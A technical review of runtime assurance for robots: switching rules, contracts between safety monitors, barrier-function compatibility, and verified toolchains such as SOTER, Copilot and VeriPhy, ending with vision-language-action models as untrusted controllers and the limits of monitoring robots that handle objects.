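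The alternative to contracts is a global decision module that covers all 2ⁿ combinations of controllers. At every decision, it checks that the robot will stay safe until the next decision, and that the robot will then be inside the region from which the current combination can keep it safe indefinitely. If either check fails, the module looks for a combination that passes both. It may find safe combinations that the contracts would exclude. The rover would need only four such regions, but the number doubles with every additional component.

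### What the Quickbot case study proves

Phan and colleagues tested their architecture on a model of Quickbot, a small two-wheeled rover from an online robotics course. The rover has to visit a list of targets without a map, and its distance sensors have blind spots. The control system has three components: a mission planner that runs every 200 milliseconds, a navigation component that runs every 100, and a combined model of the motor control and the rover's physics that runs every 50.

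*The rover never runs out of energy.* Because it has no map, the only route that it knows to be open is the one it has just driven. It therefore records its position at every navigation step and retraces the path to the last charging station it passed. The mission planner orders it back when

B ≤ E_MP + E₁₈₀ + BE_MP + (1 + ε)·FE

where B is the remaining charge, E_MP is the most energy the rover can use in one planner period, E₁₈₀ is the cost of turning around, BE_MP is the cost of driving back over one period's distance, and FE is the energy used since the last station. The constant ε covers any extra cost of the return trip. With E_MP and BE_MP equal to 3, and E₁₈₀ and ε equal to zero, this is the rule from the example above.

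The proof shows that the rover always has enough energy to return, whichever controller is running before and after a decision. It relies on the navigation module's guarantee about how much energy the return trip uses, and a separate proof shows that the retracing controller meets this guarantee.

In a Matlab simulation, the rover reached its first target without recharging. On the way to the second, its charge fell to 29.07 out of 100 and the planner sent it back to the station. It arrived with 0.07 units left, recharged fully and took a different route to the target.

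Phan and colleagues present the 0.07 as a sign that the switching rule is not overly cautious. The result also depends heavily on ε, which they set to zero because the simulated rover followed its path without errors. A return trip that used 0.3% more energy would have emptied the battery. A real rover's wheels slip, so it needs a larger ε based on measurements. Phan and colleagues left sensor and motor errors to future work.

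*The rover never hits a stationary obstacle.* During normal driving, an earlier Simplex design, which Phan and colleagues nested inside the advanced controller for navigation, stops the rover in time. On the way back, the rover is safe because it retraces a path that was free of obstacles.

The retracing therefore has to be accurate, so the rover calculates the commands that bring it as close as possible to each recorded position. Phan and colleagues rejected a simpler method, in which the rover turns towards each recorded position and drives straight to it, because the rover would cut corners and might hit something. They also rejected replaying the recorded motor commands in reverse, because small errors would add up. The proof also assumes that the rover can stop instantly, which a heavy or fast robot cannot do.

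The third property is that *the rover visits all its targets by a deadline*. It requires different assumptions, namely that the rover has a map and enough charge for the whole mission. Navigation's safe controller guarantees a maximum travel time between any two points, for example by planning a route on the map and driving it at constant speed. The mission planner adds up the maximum times for the remaining targets and switches when the total exceeds the time left. The inequality in the published switching condition is reversed, so taken literally it would trigger the switch while there was still plenty of time, but the explanation in words is clear.

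Phan and colleagues only outline the proof of this property and report no simulation of it. They also don't combine the property with the energy guarantee. The two can conflict, because a rover that goes back to recharge may miss its deadline.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) evaluates whether a car following a high-level command could still reach its checkpoints, stay out of restricted regions and finish within its remaining budget. According to the paper, most earlier work on runtime assurance concentrates on immediate dangers such as collisions.

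### Priorities, cascades and layered fallbacks

Contracts take a lot of work, so developers often use simpler arrangements to settle conflicts between modules.

| Arrangement | What happens in a conflict | Is the combination proved safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed priorities (SOTER on ROS) | The highest-priority monitor that reports danger selects the safe controller | No |
| Cascaded filters (Air Force library) | The last filter determines the command | No |
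| Layered fallbacks | A more cautious fallback takes over when the first one's assumptions fail | Yes, against collisions in one driving scenario |
| Contracts with coordinated switching | Linked components switch together | Yes, for energy and collisions on the modelled rover |

SOTER on ROS uses fixed priorities, with collision avoidance first and the battery last. Suppose one of the two delivery robots that Shivakumar and colleagues simulated has just enough charge to reach its charging station, and the other robot is about to cross its route. The battery monitor's response is to drive to the station now, and the collision monitor's response is to wait. Each response prevents the danger its own monitor checks for. Because collisions have priority, the robot waits, and its computer and sensors use up the charge it needed for the drive. If the battery had priority, the robot would drive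 into the other one. To avoid both outcomes, the two modules would need a contract in which the collision module guarantees a limit on the wait and the battery monitor reserves enough charge for the longest possible wait.

A fixed order allows a proof for the top module. Everything below that module can count as part of its unverified advanced controller, so Theorem 3.1 can still apply to it. Lower modules lose their guarantee whenever a higher one takes over.

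*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes a choice between a single recovery system that covers several dangers and separate monitors and recovery controllers. A single system can take conflicts into account and may find a better response than any specialised one. With separate monitors and controllers, the decision module is harder to verify because it has to choose correctly when the robot is about to cross several safety boundaries at once.

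*Cascaded filters.* Ravaioli and colleagues describe no theorem for the Air Force library's cascade, in which the most important filter comes last.

The example robot is 0.7 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s. The active set invariance filter allows only accelerations of −2 m/s² or lower. Suppose a second filter, which prevents a vehicle close behind from running into the robot, allows only −1 m/s² or higher. If the wall filter runs first, the second filter changes its output from −2 to −1 m/s², and if the robot keeps braking at that rate, it hits the wall at about 1.6 m/s. In the opposite order, the robot brakes harder and the vehicle behind may hit it. Neither order works because no acceleration satisfies both filters.

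*Layered fallbacks.* A car that has to pull over on a motorway has two reasonable fallbacks. It can change lanes and stop at a chosen place on the shoulder, or it can brake to keep its distance from the car in front. Stopping on the shoulder is better, but planning it requires stronger assumptions about the other cars.

Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, combine the two in layers. The pull-over controller serves as the safe controller for an unverified planner, and the braking controller serves as the safe controller for the pull-over controller. They prove two guarantees:

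- *Strong guarantee:* if the other cars keep a constant speed, the car avoids collisions and any completed manoeuvre ends at the chosen place.
- *Weak guarantee:* if the other cars change speed, the car still avoids collisions with the cars ahead, provided nobody drives into it from behind. It may not reach the chosen place.

The proofs use statements of the form A : [P] α [Q] : G. If P holds when program α starts and A holds while it runs, then G holds throughout and Q holds when α ends. To combine two controllers, the developer must show that whenever the first stops, the state satisfies the starting condition P of the second. In the pull-over example, the pull-over controller always keeps the distance that the braking controller needs, so the braking controller can take over at any moment.

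This avoids the conflict between the two delivery robots' monitors because both fallbacks protect against the same danger, and the less cautious one keeps the robot within the region from which the more cautious one can recover. It does not show how to combine fallbacks for unrelated dangers, such as collisions and an empty battery.

The proof for the layered controller also does not show that the manoeuvre ends, because control could pass back and forth between two controllers forever. For a pair of controllers, Eberhart and colleagues propose either a counter that limits the number of switches or a timer that makes each takeover last a minimum time and keeps the fallback in control after a fixed deadline. SOTER's theorem does not have this problem because it guarantees only that the robot stays safe.

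Eberhart and colleagues simulated the layered controller with a prototype planner from Mazda as the advanced controller. They varied the stopping place, the starting positions and speeds, and whether and when the other cars braked. The car never collided, and it reached the shoulder in every setting where the other cars kept their speed. In one run, a car in the next lane braked for two seconds while the controlled car was accelerating to merge. The braking controller took over. Once the danger had passed, the pull-over controller merged the car behind another car instead of in front of it, and the car still stopped at the chosen place.

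### Finding one command that satisfies every filter

A developer can replace a cascade with a single filter that enforces all the constraints at once. This works only if, in every state the robot may enter, at least one command satisfies all of them. Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, call constraints compatible in a state where such a command exists.

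They give a test for constraints of the form cᵢ + dᵢ·u ≥ 0, where u is the command. The developer multiplies the left side of each constraint by a non-negative weight and adds the results. The constraints are compatible if this sum is at least zero for every set of weights that cancels the terms with u. For the robot between the wall and the vehicle, the constraints are −2 − a ≥ 0 and 1 + a ≥ 0. Adding their left sides with equal weights of 1 cancels a and leaves −1, so the constraints are incompatible.

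Cohen and colleagues also prove that one common group of constraints is always compatible. Each constraint keeps a quantity, such as a drone's height or sideways position, between a lower and an upper limit. The robot needs as many independent controls as there are quantities, so that it can adjust each quantity without disturbing the others. The lower limit then sets a minimum for the control and the upper limit sets a maximum, and they prove that the maximum is always higher. The proof uses the same tuning constants for both limits, so it does not automatically cover two filters that separate teams have tuned differently.

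The result also doesn't account for the limits of the motors. Braking at 6 m/s² might satisfy every constraint in a filter when the robot can brake at only 4 m/s². *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) points out that several safety requirements and motor limits can conflict, so that a filter has a solution in only some states. For linear systems with linear constraints, it identifies conflicts that tuning cannot remove.

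In *Safety of Layered Control Systems via Control Barrier Morphisms*, Ames, Moeller and colleagues (2026) prove a more general theorem about composition. They start with a safety certificate for each part of a system, a function that shows which commands keep that part safe. These certificates combine into one for the whole system if they agree on everything the parts share and if every state has a command that satisfies all of them. Ames and colleagues stress that the second condition needs its own proof, because a safe controller for each part does not guarantee that one exists for all parts together.

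They also apply the theory to two layers of the kind found on the patrol drone. A safety filter chooses velocities using a simple model of the robot, and a tracking controller makes the real robot follow them. The filter lets the safety margin h shrink at a rate of at most α, and the tracking controller reduces its error at a rate of at least λ. If λ is greater than α, the robot stays safe as long as it starts in a state where

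(λ − α)·h ≥ γ·V

where V measures the tracking error and γ is a constant that describes how strongly the error affects the margin. The tracking controller has to correct its errors faster than the filter uses up the margin, and a robot with a large initial error has to start further from danger. This is similar to a contract, with a guaranteed rate of correction in place of Quickbot's guaranteed return cost.

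Ames and colleagues expect the composition theorem to extend to three or more layers, such as planning, trajectory generation and real-time control, but they have not proved it. Combining different kinds of evidence is further from a solution. One open challenge listed in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) is turning proofs, tests and runtime monitoring of individual components into a justified claim about the whole system. The paper proposes basing such a claim on explicit contracts, partly so that developers who update one component do not have to re-establish the safety of the rest.

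## From specification to running code

A contract protects a robot only if the code on the robot's computer enforces it. Several links connect the sentence an engineer writes to the instructions a processor executes:

1. *Requirement to formula.* An engineer turns a sentence such as "the drone must not hit a wall" into a precise statement.
2. *Formula to monitor.* The engineer or a tool turns the statement into a program that checks it while the robot runs.
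3. *Monitor to source code.* A generator translates this program into a language such as C.
4. *Source code to machine code.* A compiler produces the instructions for the robot's processor.
5. *Middleware and drivers.* Other software, such as ROS, brings sensor readings to the monitor and carries its decisions to the motors.

An error in any step from specification to running code can leave the robot unprotected, even if the other steps are correct. Safe-ROS's proof about its interceptor, for example, covers a Dafny model but not the step from that model to the Python code on the robot. Developers can prove a step correct, test it or assume it is correct, and toolchains differ widely in which steps they prove.

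### SOTER's generated code and test engine

SOTER's compiler translates a program into C. Topics and nodes become fixed arrays, and each node's code becomes a C function. The decision modules update a shared table of which controllers may publish. A runtime system, also in C, calls the nodes at their scheduled times.

Desai and colleagues define mathematically what a SOTER program should do, but they do not prove that the compiler and the runtime system follow this definition. If the runtime system read the wrong entry in the table, the advanced controller could keep steering after a switch. Theorem 3.1 does not rule this out, because it concerns the formal model and not the C code.

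They rely on testing instead. The compiler generates a second version of the C code for a test engine, which takes over the scheduling and works through the possible orders in which the nodes can run.

The three nodes in the sample module `SafeMotionPrimitive` run every 10, 60 and 150 milliseconds, so their schedule repeats every 300 milliseconds. In each repetition, all three nodes are due at the same instant once, and two of them are due at the same instant five times. The nodes can therefore run in 3! × 2⁵ = 192 different orders per repetition. An error that occurs only in one particular order could stay hidden through many test flights, but a systematic search can find it.

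The test engine can't control what happens inside a third-party planner or a neural network, so the developer replaces each one with an abstraction in SOTER's language. For a planner, this could be a node that publishes arbitrary plans. The test results apply to the real planner only if the abstraction can do everything the real planner can. For example, if the abstraction always publishes its plans on time, the tests won't cover what happens when the real planner hangs.

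The engine also considers only schedules in which the nodes' timing varies within set bounds. This keeps the search smaller but presumably excludes delays as long as those that caused SOTER's 34 simulated crashes. Desai and colleagues report no results from the test engine, so it is unclear how many errors it found.

The engine builds on earlier work in the Drona project. In 2017, Desai, Dreossi and Seshia combined model checking with runtime checks of the model's assumptions. For example, a model checker might use a simplified model in which a drone always stays within a narrow corridor as it flies to its next waypoint. If the real drone leaves the corridor, a monitor can detect in flight that the model checker's result no longer applies.

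### One requirement from English to ROS 2

A developer using SOTER writes the tests on the robot's state by hand. A set of NASA tools generates a monitor from a written requirement. *Monitoring ROS2* (Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) follows one requirement through each tool.

The example is a quadrotor for city transport. In strong wind its motors draw more current, and if this goes on too long, the aircraft may not have enough energy to reach its destination. Therefore, if a motor's current and the wind speed both stay above their thresholds for 10 seconds, the engineers require the current to fall to its threshold or below within the next 10 seconds.

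*Structured English.* The engineer enters the requirement in FRET, the Formal Requirement Elicitation Tool, which accepts a restricted form of English with up to six fields. Four of them carry the content here:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | `persisted(10, current_consumption > cc_t & wind_speed > ws_t)` |
| Component | `ROS_component` |
| Timing | `within 10 seconds` |
| Response | `current_consumption <= cc_t` |

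*Temporal logic.* FRET translates the entry into a logic with time limits. In outline, the formula is

G(start → F≤₁₀ low)

where "start" becomes true once both readings have been high for ten time units, and "low" means that the current is at or below its threshold. A monitor can't look into the future, so FRET also produces a version that refers only to the past. In this version, if "start" occurred ten steps ago, "low" must have been true at some step since then. FRET includes a simulator that engineers can use to check whether the formula means what they intended.

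A second tool, Ogma, converts the past-time formula into a program in the Copilot language. Every variable in Copilot is a stream, a sequence with one value for each time step.

The Copilot compiler turns the stream program into C99, a standard version of C. The main function in the generated code is `step()`. Before each call, the surrounding program copies the latest readings into two global variables. If the aircraft has violated the requirement, `step()` calls `handlerpropROS_001()`. Copilot accepts only programs that need a limited history, so the memory a monitor uses is fixed in advance. According to Hackage's *copilot*, the C code also runs in constant time.

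Ogma then generates a ROS 2 package with a node that wraps the C code. The node subscribes to `motor/current` and `windspeed`, calls `step()` whenever a message arrives on either topic, and publishes a message on `copilot/handlerpropROS_001` for each violation. A separate node writes the violations to the log.

The engineer never has to write C or ROS code, which removes many opportunities for mistakes. But mistakes can still enter in the last step, where Ogma needs a file that assigns each variable to a topic. Both variables in the example are decimal numbers, so an engineer who swapped the two topics would get a package that compiles but checks the wrong data.

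The other weak point is that the `persisted` condition measures time in steps, and the node runs one step per incoming message. If each topic delivers ten messages per second, the monitor takes 20 steps per second. Ten steps then last half a second instead of ten seconds, and an ordinary gust could cause a false alarm. The time limits are correct only if messages arrive at the rate the engineer assumed. Perez and colleagues list running the monitors on a fixed clock as a future extension.

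### From a warning to a takeover

The generated node only reports violations. *Ogma*, in the documentation for Space ROS (a version of ROS for spacecraft), states that "it is the user's responsibility to determine how to address them." For runtime assurance, the developer must therefore add the safe controller and the switching logic.

The requirement would also have to change, because the monitor in the example reports a violation only after the motor has drawn too much current for 20 seconds. That may be early enough for an operator to change the route, but a takeover needs an earlier trigger, such as the battery rule from SOTER's drone.

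A missing report is also hard to interpret. In the 2022 version, the messages are empty, so a node reports a violation by sending one and sends none during normal operation. It also sends none if it has crashed or receives no sensor data. An expiring lease would guard against mistaking these failures for normal operation.

Some of these limits have since eased. NASA's release notes for Ogma show that version 1.7.0 let developers attach data to a report. In 2026 NASA announced with version 4.7.1 of Copilot that Ogma could also generate the logic of an application, not just its monitors. A developer could therefore write a simple decision module in Copilot. The battery rule would take one line:

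```
trigger "land" (charge - maxUse < reserve) []
```

A reachability calculation for a moving drone would be much harder to express this way, although a developer could compute the switching boundary beforehand.

### How the Copilot verifier checks the C code

An error in Copilot's compiler could produce a faulty monitor from a correct stream program. In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026), Scott, Perez and colleagues describe a tool that looks for such errors. They first presented it in 2023.

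The verifier checks each C program after the compiler has produced it, an approach called translation validation. This takes much less work than proving the compiler correct for every program, and Scott and colleagues finished the project in just under a year. The verifier has only 1,854 lines of code because it relies on existing tools for most of the reasoning.

They explain the method with a thermostat that averages five temperature readings, turns the heating on below 18 °C and turns it off above 21 °C. With simplified names, the generated C code does this:

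```
void step(void) {
  float avg = mean(buf);           // five stored readings
  if (avg < 18) heat_on(avg);
  if (avg > 21) heat_off(avg);
  buf[pos] = to_celsius(reading);  // overwrite the oldest
  pos = (pos + 1) % 5;
}
```

The stream program has no buffer. It describes an endless sequence of temperatures that begins with five values of 19.5. The verifier has to show that the buffer always holds the five values that the stream program would use at that moment. The proof has two parts:

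- *The start.* All five buffer entries equal 19.5, as in the stream. This gives five small statements to prove.
- *One step.* The verifier assumes that the buffer and the stream match at some arbitrary time, with unknown values in place of numbers. It advances both programs by one step and checks that they still match and that they call the same functions with the same arguments. This part has 44 statements, 30 of which ensure that the C code never reads or writes outside the buffer.

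If the programs match at the start and every step preserves the match, they match forever. This relationship is called a bisimulation. A tool called Crucible simulates the C code with unknown values, and an automatic solver searches for numbers that would make a statement false. If the solver shows that there are none, the statement is proved. The solver can't express the final argument, which extends the result from single steps to an endless run, so that argument comes from the theory of bisimulation.

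The verifier found errors when Scott and colleagues ran it on Copilot's own test examples. For instance, the generated C code for the function that returns a number's sign gave 1 for zero, where the Copilot definition gives 0. Other errors involved unsafe memory access. The developers have fixed all of them.

### A correct translation of the wrong program

A successful proof means that the C code does what the stream program describes, but not that the stream program is what the engineer wanted. For example, the thermostat's code compares the average with the thresholds before it stores the new reading, so each reading takes effect one step late.

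Suppose the temperature jumps to 38.2 °C. The average at that step is still 19.5 °C, so the heating stays on. At the next step the average is 23.2 °C, and the heating switches off. The stream program has the same one-step delay as the C code, so the verifier is right to accept the code. The delay is harmless in a thermostat, but in an obstacle monitor it would use up part of the time available for a handover.

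The proof also depends on several assumptions:

- *The compiler for C.* The verifier examines the output of the Clang compiler with optimisation switched off. Developers may use stronger optimisation for the robot, and they then have to trust that it does not change the program's behaviour.
- *Decimal arithmetic.* By default, the verifier checks only that both programs apply the same operations in the same order. If rounding makes the result inaccurate in both, the proof still succeeds. A more precise mode exists, but it does not support functions such as sines.
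- *Facts supplied by the user.* A monitor that adds 1 to a whole number can overflow. The user may declare that the number never reaches its maximum, and the verifier takes this as given. If the declaration is wrong, the proof no longer covers the running monitor.
- *The surrounding code.* The functions that respond to a violation must not corrupt the monitor's memory. The ROS 2 node that Ogma generates is also outside the proof, including the file that assigns variables to topics.

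The verifier sometimes rejects a correct program. In one example, a stream that alternates between 1 and 0 selects an entry from a two-item list, which is safe. But the verifier replaces the stream's values with unknown ones, so it cannot complete the proof unless the user declares that the values are always 0 or 1.

Scott and colleagues also tested the verifier on a monitor that checks whether a drone is too close to another aircraft. The verifier proved the one substantial statement in less than a second, although the formulas are long.

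NASA's Langley Research Center has flown drones with verified Copilot monitors, which warned of dangerous flight mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. These monitors ran on NASA's Core Flight System rather than ROS. The proof covered their translation into C, but only randomised tests supported the claim that they used limited time and memory.

The tools remain under active development. Stackage listed version 4.8 of *copilot-libraries* in September 2026. The verifier is part of the Copilot suite, which has a new release every two months. Ogma reached version 1.13.0 in March 2026. According to NASA's release notes, this version can formally analyse a set of requirements and check whether they are consistent. Such a check can reveal two requirements that no robot could satisfy together. In autumn 2025, Perez announced work on a graphical interface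 for the whole process, from requirements and design to live missions.

### Monitors from a proved model of motion

Copilot's proof starts from the stream program, which does not model physics. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) begins with a model of the robot's motion and extends that model's safety proof to machine code.

In their example, a robot drives along a corridor towards an obstacle at distance d. Its top speed is V, and its controller runs at least once every ε seconds. The model allows two actions:

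- The robot may drive at any speed from 0 to V, provided d ≥ εV.
- The robot may stop at any time.

The condition d ≥ εV ensures that the robot can't reach the obstacle before the controller runs again, even at top speed. The model assumes that the robot stops instantly. An engineer proves in KeYmaera X, the successor to KeYmaera, that d never falls below zero.

This proof applies only to a robot that behaves like the model. A method called ModelPlex therefore derives two monitors from the model and its proof. If v⁺, d⁺ and t⁺ stand for the new speed, the new distance and the time since the controller last ran, the core conditions are:

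- *Control monitor:* (d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) or v⁺ = 0
- *Plant monitor:* 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε and d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺)

The control monitor checks the advanced controller's command before it reaches the motors. If the command fails the check, the fallback sets the speed to zero. Engineers call the physical system under control the "plant", and the plant monitor compares the next sensor readings with the model. VeriPhy combines both monitors and the fallback into a loop, called the sandbox, that surrounds the advanced controller.

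Bohrer and colleagues used a top speed of 25 cm/s and a maximum delay of 0.22 seconds, so the control monitor allows driving only at a distance of 5.5 cm or more. If the robot drives at top speed and the next reading comes after 0.2 seconds, the plant monitor accepts any distance of at least 25 × 0.02 = 0.5 cm, which is enough room for the remaining 0.02 seconds. It does not require the exact distance that the model predicts, because a real sensor would then cause constant false alarms.

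The two monitors offer different protection. When the control monitor rejects a command, the fallback is provably safe in the model. If the plant monitor's check fails, the robot is outside the conditions that the proof covers, and the program exits the loop and calls emergency code. The user has to supply this code, and there is no guarantee that it will work.

VeriPhy's condition t⁺ ≤ ε counts a late control cycle as a violation, whereas SOTER's theorem assumes on-time execution. But VeriPhy's program can detect the delay only once it runs again, and by then the robot may have driven too far, so a lease close to the motors would still be useful.

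### From exact numbers to machine code

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that ModelPlex's monitors can't run directly on a computer because they use exact real numbers. VeriPhy replaces each number with an interval between two 32-bit integers that is certain to contain it. A comparison can then be true, false or unknown. For example, if a distance is only known to lie between 5.4 and 5.6 cm, the test for whether it is at least 5.5 cm returns unknown. The program treats this as a failure and stops the robot.

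The robot measures time in milliseconds, speed in millimetres per second and distance in micrometres, so multiplying speed by time gives distance without conversion. The longest distance in the tests, 75 cm, is 750,000 micrometres, far below the limit of about 2.1 billion for a 32-bit integer. If a calculation exceeds the limit, the program replaces the result with infinity, which keeps the interval correct.

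Each stage from the model to the processor has its own proof:

| Stage | What the proof establishes | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The modelled robot never hits the obstacle | KeYmaera X |
| Sandbox | The loop with both monitors and the fallback is also safe | KeYmaera X |
| Integer arithmetic | A check that succeeds with intervals is true of the exact numbers | Isabelle/HOL |
| Program | A program in the language CakeML carries out the sandbox loop | HOL4 |
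| Machine code | The processor's instructions do what the CakeML program does | CakeML's verified compiler |

Bohrer and colleagues also built an independent checker for KeYmaera X's proofs and verified it in Isabelle/HOL. The safety proofs for their sandboxes have around 200,000 steps, and the checker took 6.5 seconds to check the corridor robot's proof. If an error in KeYmaera X produced an invalid proof, it would therefore go unnoticed only if the checker accepted the proof too.

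The final theorem covers every step from the specification to the running code. The robot is in a safe state as long as the program has reported no violation, the program has not run out of memory, and the code that connects it to the sensors and motors works as specified.

### VeriPhy's robot tests

Bohrer and colleagues tested the corridor sandbox on a GoPiGo3, a small robot with two motors, a laser distance sensor and a Raspberry Pi computer. The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove towards it at 10, 15, 20 or 25 cm/s. One advanced controller behaved correctly, while another suddenly accelerated to top speed near the obstacle.

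The correct controller stopped the robot without intervention from the sandbox. With the faulty controller, the fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot came to rest about 2.6 cm away. A takeover inside the 5.5 cm limit is expected because the robot covers about 5 cm between checks at top speed. When the obstacle moved away, the robot followed it, and when the obstacle approached, the robot stopped before reaching it.

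These results suggest that the sandbox doesn't make the controller too cautious, since the robot drove freely until it was within a few centimetres of the obstacle. They are weaker evidence of reliability, because Bohrer and colleagues don't report how many runs they made, and because the robot was slow and needed only about 2.5 cm to stop.

The simulations included sensor errors and an obstacle that deliberately moved towards the robot. Small errors caused no alarms, while large errors and the hostile obstacle triggered the plant monitor. According to the text, the fallback then kept the robot safe, but the caption of the accompanying plot refers to collisions caused by the environment. The theorem allows for either outcome because it guarantees nothing after the plant monitor is triggered.

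### What VeriPhy still assumes

The proof treats every sensor reading as exact, but the robot's distance sensor could be wrong by up to 3 cm and detected only about 94% of obstacles. Bohrer and colleagues left a margin of about 3 cm for sensor and motor errors, which doesn't help when the sensor misses an obstacle. They note that wider intervals could represent sensor errors within the proof.

Six functions connect the verified program to the outside world, including ones that read the sensors, call the advanced controller and set the motors' speed. The user writes these functions, and they don't need to be proved correct. The loop waits for the advanced controller to respond, so a controller that never responded would stall the sandbox unless the user's function set a time limit.

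There is also no proof that every control cycle finishes within the limit of 220 milliseconds. Cycles took 180 to 220 milliseconds, so the longest only just met the limit. The distance sensor's driver, which was written in Python, accounted for most of that time. The program frees unused memory after every cycle to make its running time more predictable, but this does not guarantee a maximum.

The proof chain also relies on the theorem provers and an arithmetic solver. The researchers translated some definitions from Isabelle/HOL to HOL4 by hand, and a mistake in the translation could break the connection between two stages. The advanced controller must also be unable to overwrite the sandbox's memory.

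The corridor robot can only drive straight ahead. Bohrer and colleagues also generated sandboxes for a train and for a vehicle that controls its acceleration, but did not test those on hardware. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint-Following in Ground Robots* (2019) extends the method to robots that follow waypoints along curved paths with speed limits, and proves that the robot stays safe and makes progress. WPI's *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes later work that supports a wider range of models.

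### Comparing the toolchains

| Link | SOTER | FRET, Ogma and Copilot | VeriPhy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement to formula | Assumed: the developer writes the state tests | Automatic translation, which the engineer can check in a simulator | Assumed: the engineer writes the model and the safety property |
| Formula to monitor | Assumed for the state tests; the compiler generates the switching rule | Assumed: Ogma translates the formula | Proved |
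| Safety of the fallback | Assumed (P2a) | No fallback | Proved for the modelled robot |
| Monitor to source code | Systematic tests of node orders, no proof | Proved separately for each monitor | Proved |
| Source code to machine code | Assumed | Assumed | Proved |
| Middleware and drivers | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Running on time | Assumed; late steps caused 34 crashes in simulation | Tested on NASA's drones | Checked while the robot runs |

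VeriPhy has the strongest chain from specification to running code, but it requires a proved model of the robot and its surroundings, and each new kind of motion needs a new proof. Copilot can monitor almost any condition on a robot's data, even without a physical model. SOTER accepts robots such as a drone with a planner and a battery module, which is much more complex than VeriPhy's example, but it leaves most of the proofs to the developer.

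A developer could combine their strengths, for instance by writing a switching rule from a proved model as a Copilot program and then checking the C code with the Copilot verifier. Someone would still have to prove that the Copilot program matches the rule, including its arithmetic, because no existing tool connects the two.

None of the toolchains' proofs covers ROS. If VeriPhy's robot received its distance readings from a ROS topic, each reading would be slightly old by the time the sandbox used it. At 25 cm/s, a reading that is 100 milliseconds old overstates the distance to a stationary obstacle by 2.5 cm, almost the entire margin the robot had in the tests. The robot could then hit the obstacle even if the machine code correctly implemented the model.

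## Foundation models as the untrusted controller

Some newer robots use one large neural network in place of most of the chain from planner to motion controller. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the bottle on the rack", and outputs commands for an arm and gripper. These networks are far too large for existing verification tools (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026, *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*). A VLA is therefore an obvious candidate for the advanced controller in an RTA module.

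SOTER's theorem applies to a VLA as it does to any other advanced controller, provided a few lines of code clip the VLA's commands to the range used to compute the reachable sets. Many VLAs output commands in chunks. If a chunk has ten commands and the robot executes one every 50 milliseconds, the last command is based on an image that is at least 450 milliseconds old. The decision module must therefore read the sensors itself and be able to interrupt a chunk before it finishes.

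The safe set and the safe controller are much harder to provide, especially when the robot handles objects.

### Hazards that distance sensors miss

*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to move a desk lamp. The lamp's cord has snagged on the handle of a glass pitcher near the table's edge, so lifting the lamp may pull the pitcher off the table without the robot touching it. A monitor that measures the distance between the arm and the pitcher would allow the lift.

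A developer can still describe the safe set in words, but the decision module can't determine whether the robot is in it without recognising the cord and what it is attached to. That usually takes another large neural network, which nobody has verified either. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), a learned critic checks each proposed action against a safety rule written in ordinary language. If the action seems to break the rule, a second learned policy takes over. This may well prevent accidents, but SOTER's theorem doesn't apply because both the monitor and the fallback are unverified.

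There is also a limit that no monitor can overcome, which Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, express as

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

The monitor must make different decisions in two situations. Here ᾱ is the risk that it permits something unsafe, β is the share of safe opportunities it may refuse, and δ measures how well its observations distinguish the two situations. For example, lifting a pitcher may be harmful if a cord passes through its handle. If the camera cannot see whether the cord does, δ is zero, and a monitor that permits 90% of the harmless lifts must also permit at least 90% of the harmful ones. The robot needs better information, and Tsai and colleagues suggest that it look from another angle or ask the user.

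Wan and colleagues also warn about monitors that check one proposal at a time. Suppose a monitor wrongly accepts 5% of dangerous actions, with independent errors. A model that submits ten dangerous proposals has a 40% chance of getting at least one accepted, and with fifty proposals the chance is 92%. Language models often retry after a rejection, so this could easily happen without malicious intent. The solution is to bound the probability that the whole set of permitted actions contains an unsafe one. SOTER's switching rule avoids the problem because it covers every possible command, regardless of what the advanced controller proposes.

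### Stopping with a load in the gripper

A wheeled robot can usually brake and wait, but an arm holding a heavy pot has no equally simple option. The pot falls if the arm lets go, and the arm can hold on only while its motors keep working. P2a, however, requires the safe controller to keep the robot safe forever.

The best final state is usually one in which the object rests on something stable and the gripper has moved away. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, defines this as a state in which the object has suitable support, moves at less than 0.05 m/s and rotates at less than 0.25 rad/s relative to that support, and is more than 1 cm from the gripper. But a safe controller that puts a pot down has to find a free surface and plan a path to it, so it is much harder to verify than a brake.

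The monitor also has to act before the object starts to fall. *PACT* (2026) counts a free fall of more than 5 cm as a safety violation, and an object falls that far in a tenth of a second. The safe set therefore has to include a condition on the grip.

Even stopping the arm can make it drop an object. Suppose a gripper presses on a 1.2 kg object from both sides with 15 newtons, and the friction coefficient is 0.5. Friction can support 2 × 0.5 × 15 = 15 newtons, and the object weighs 11.8 newtons, so the grip holds when the arm is still. If the arm is moving down and brakes at 4 m/s², friction has to supply 1.2 × (9.8 + 4) = 16.6 newtons, so the object slips. To keep hold of the object, the arm must brake at no more than about 2.7 m/s². At that rate it needs almost 5 cm to stop from 0.5 m/s, and the switching rule has to allow for this distance.

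The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) falls back to an emergency stop if no command would keep the gripper clear of obstacles. Whether stopping is safe depends on the gripper's speed and what it is holding.

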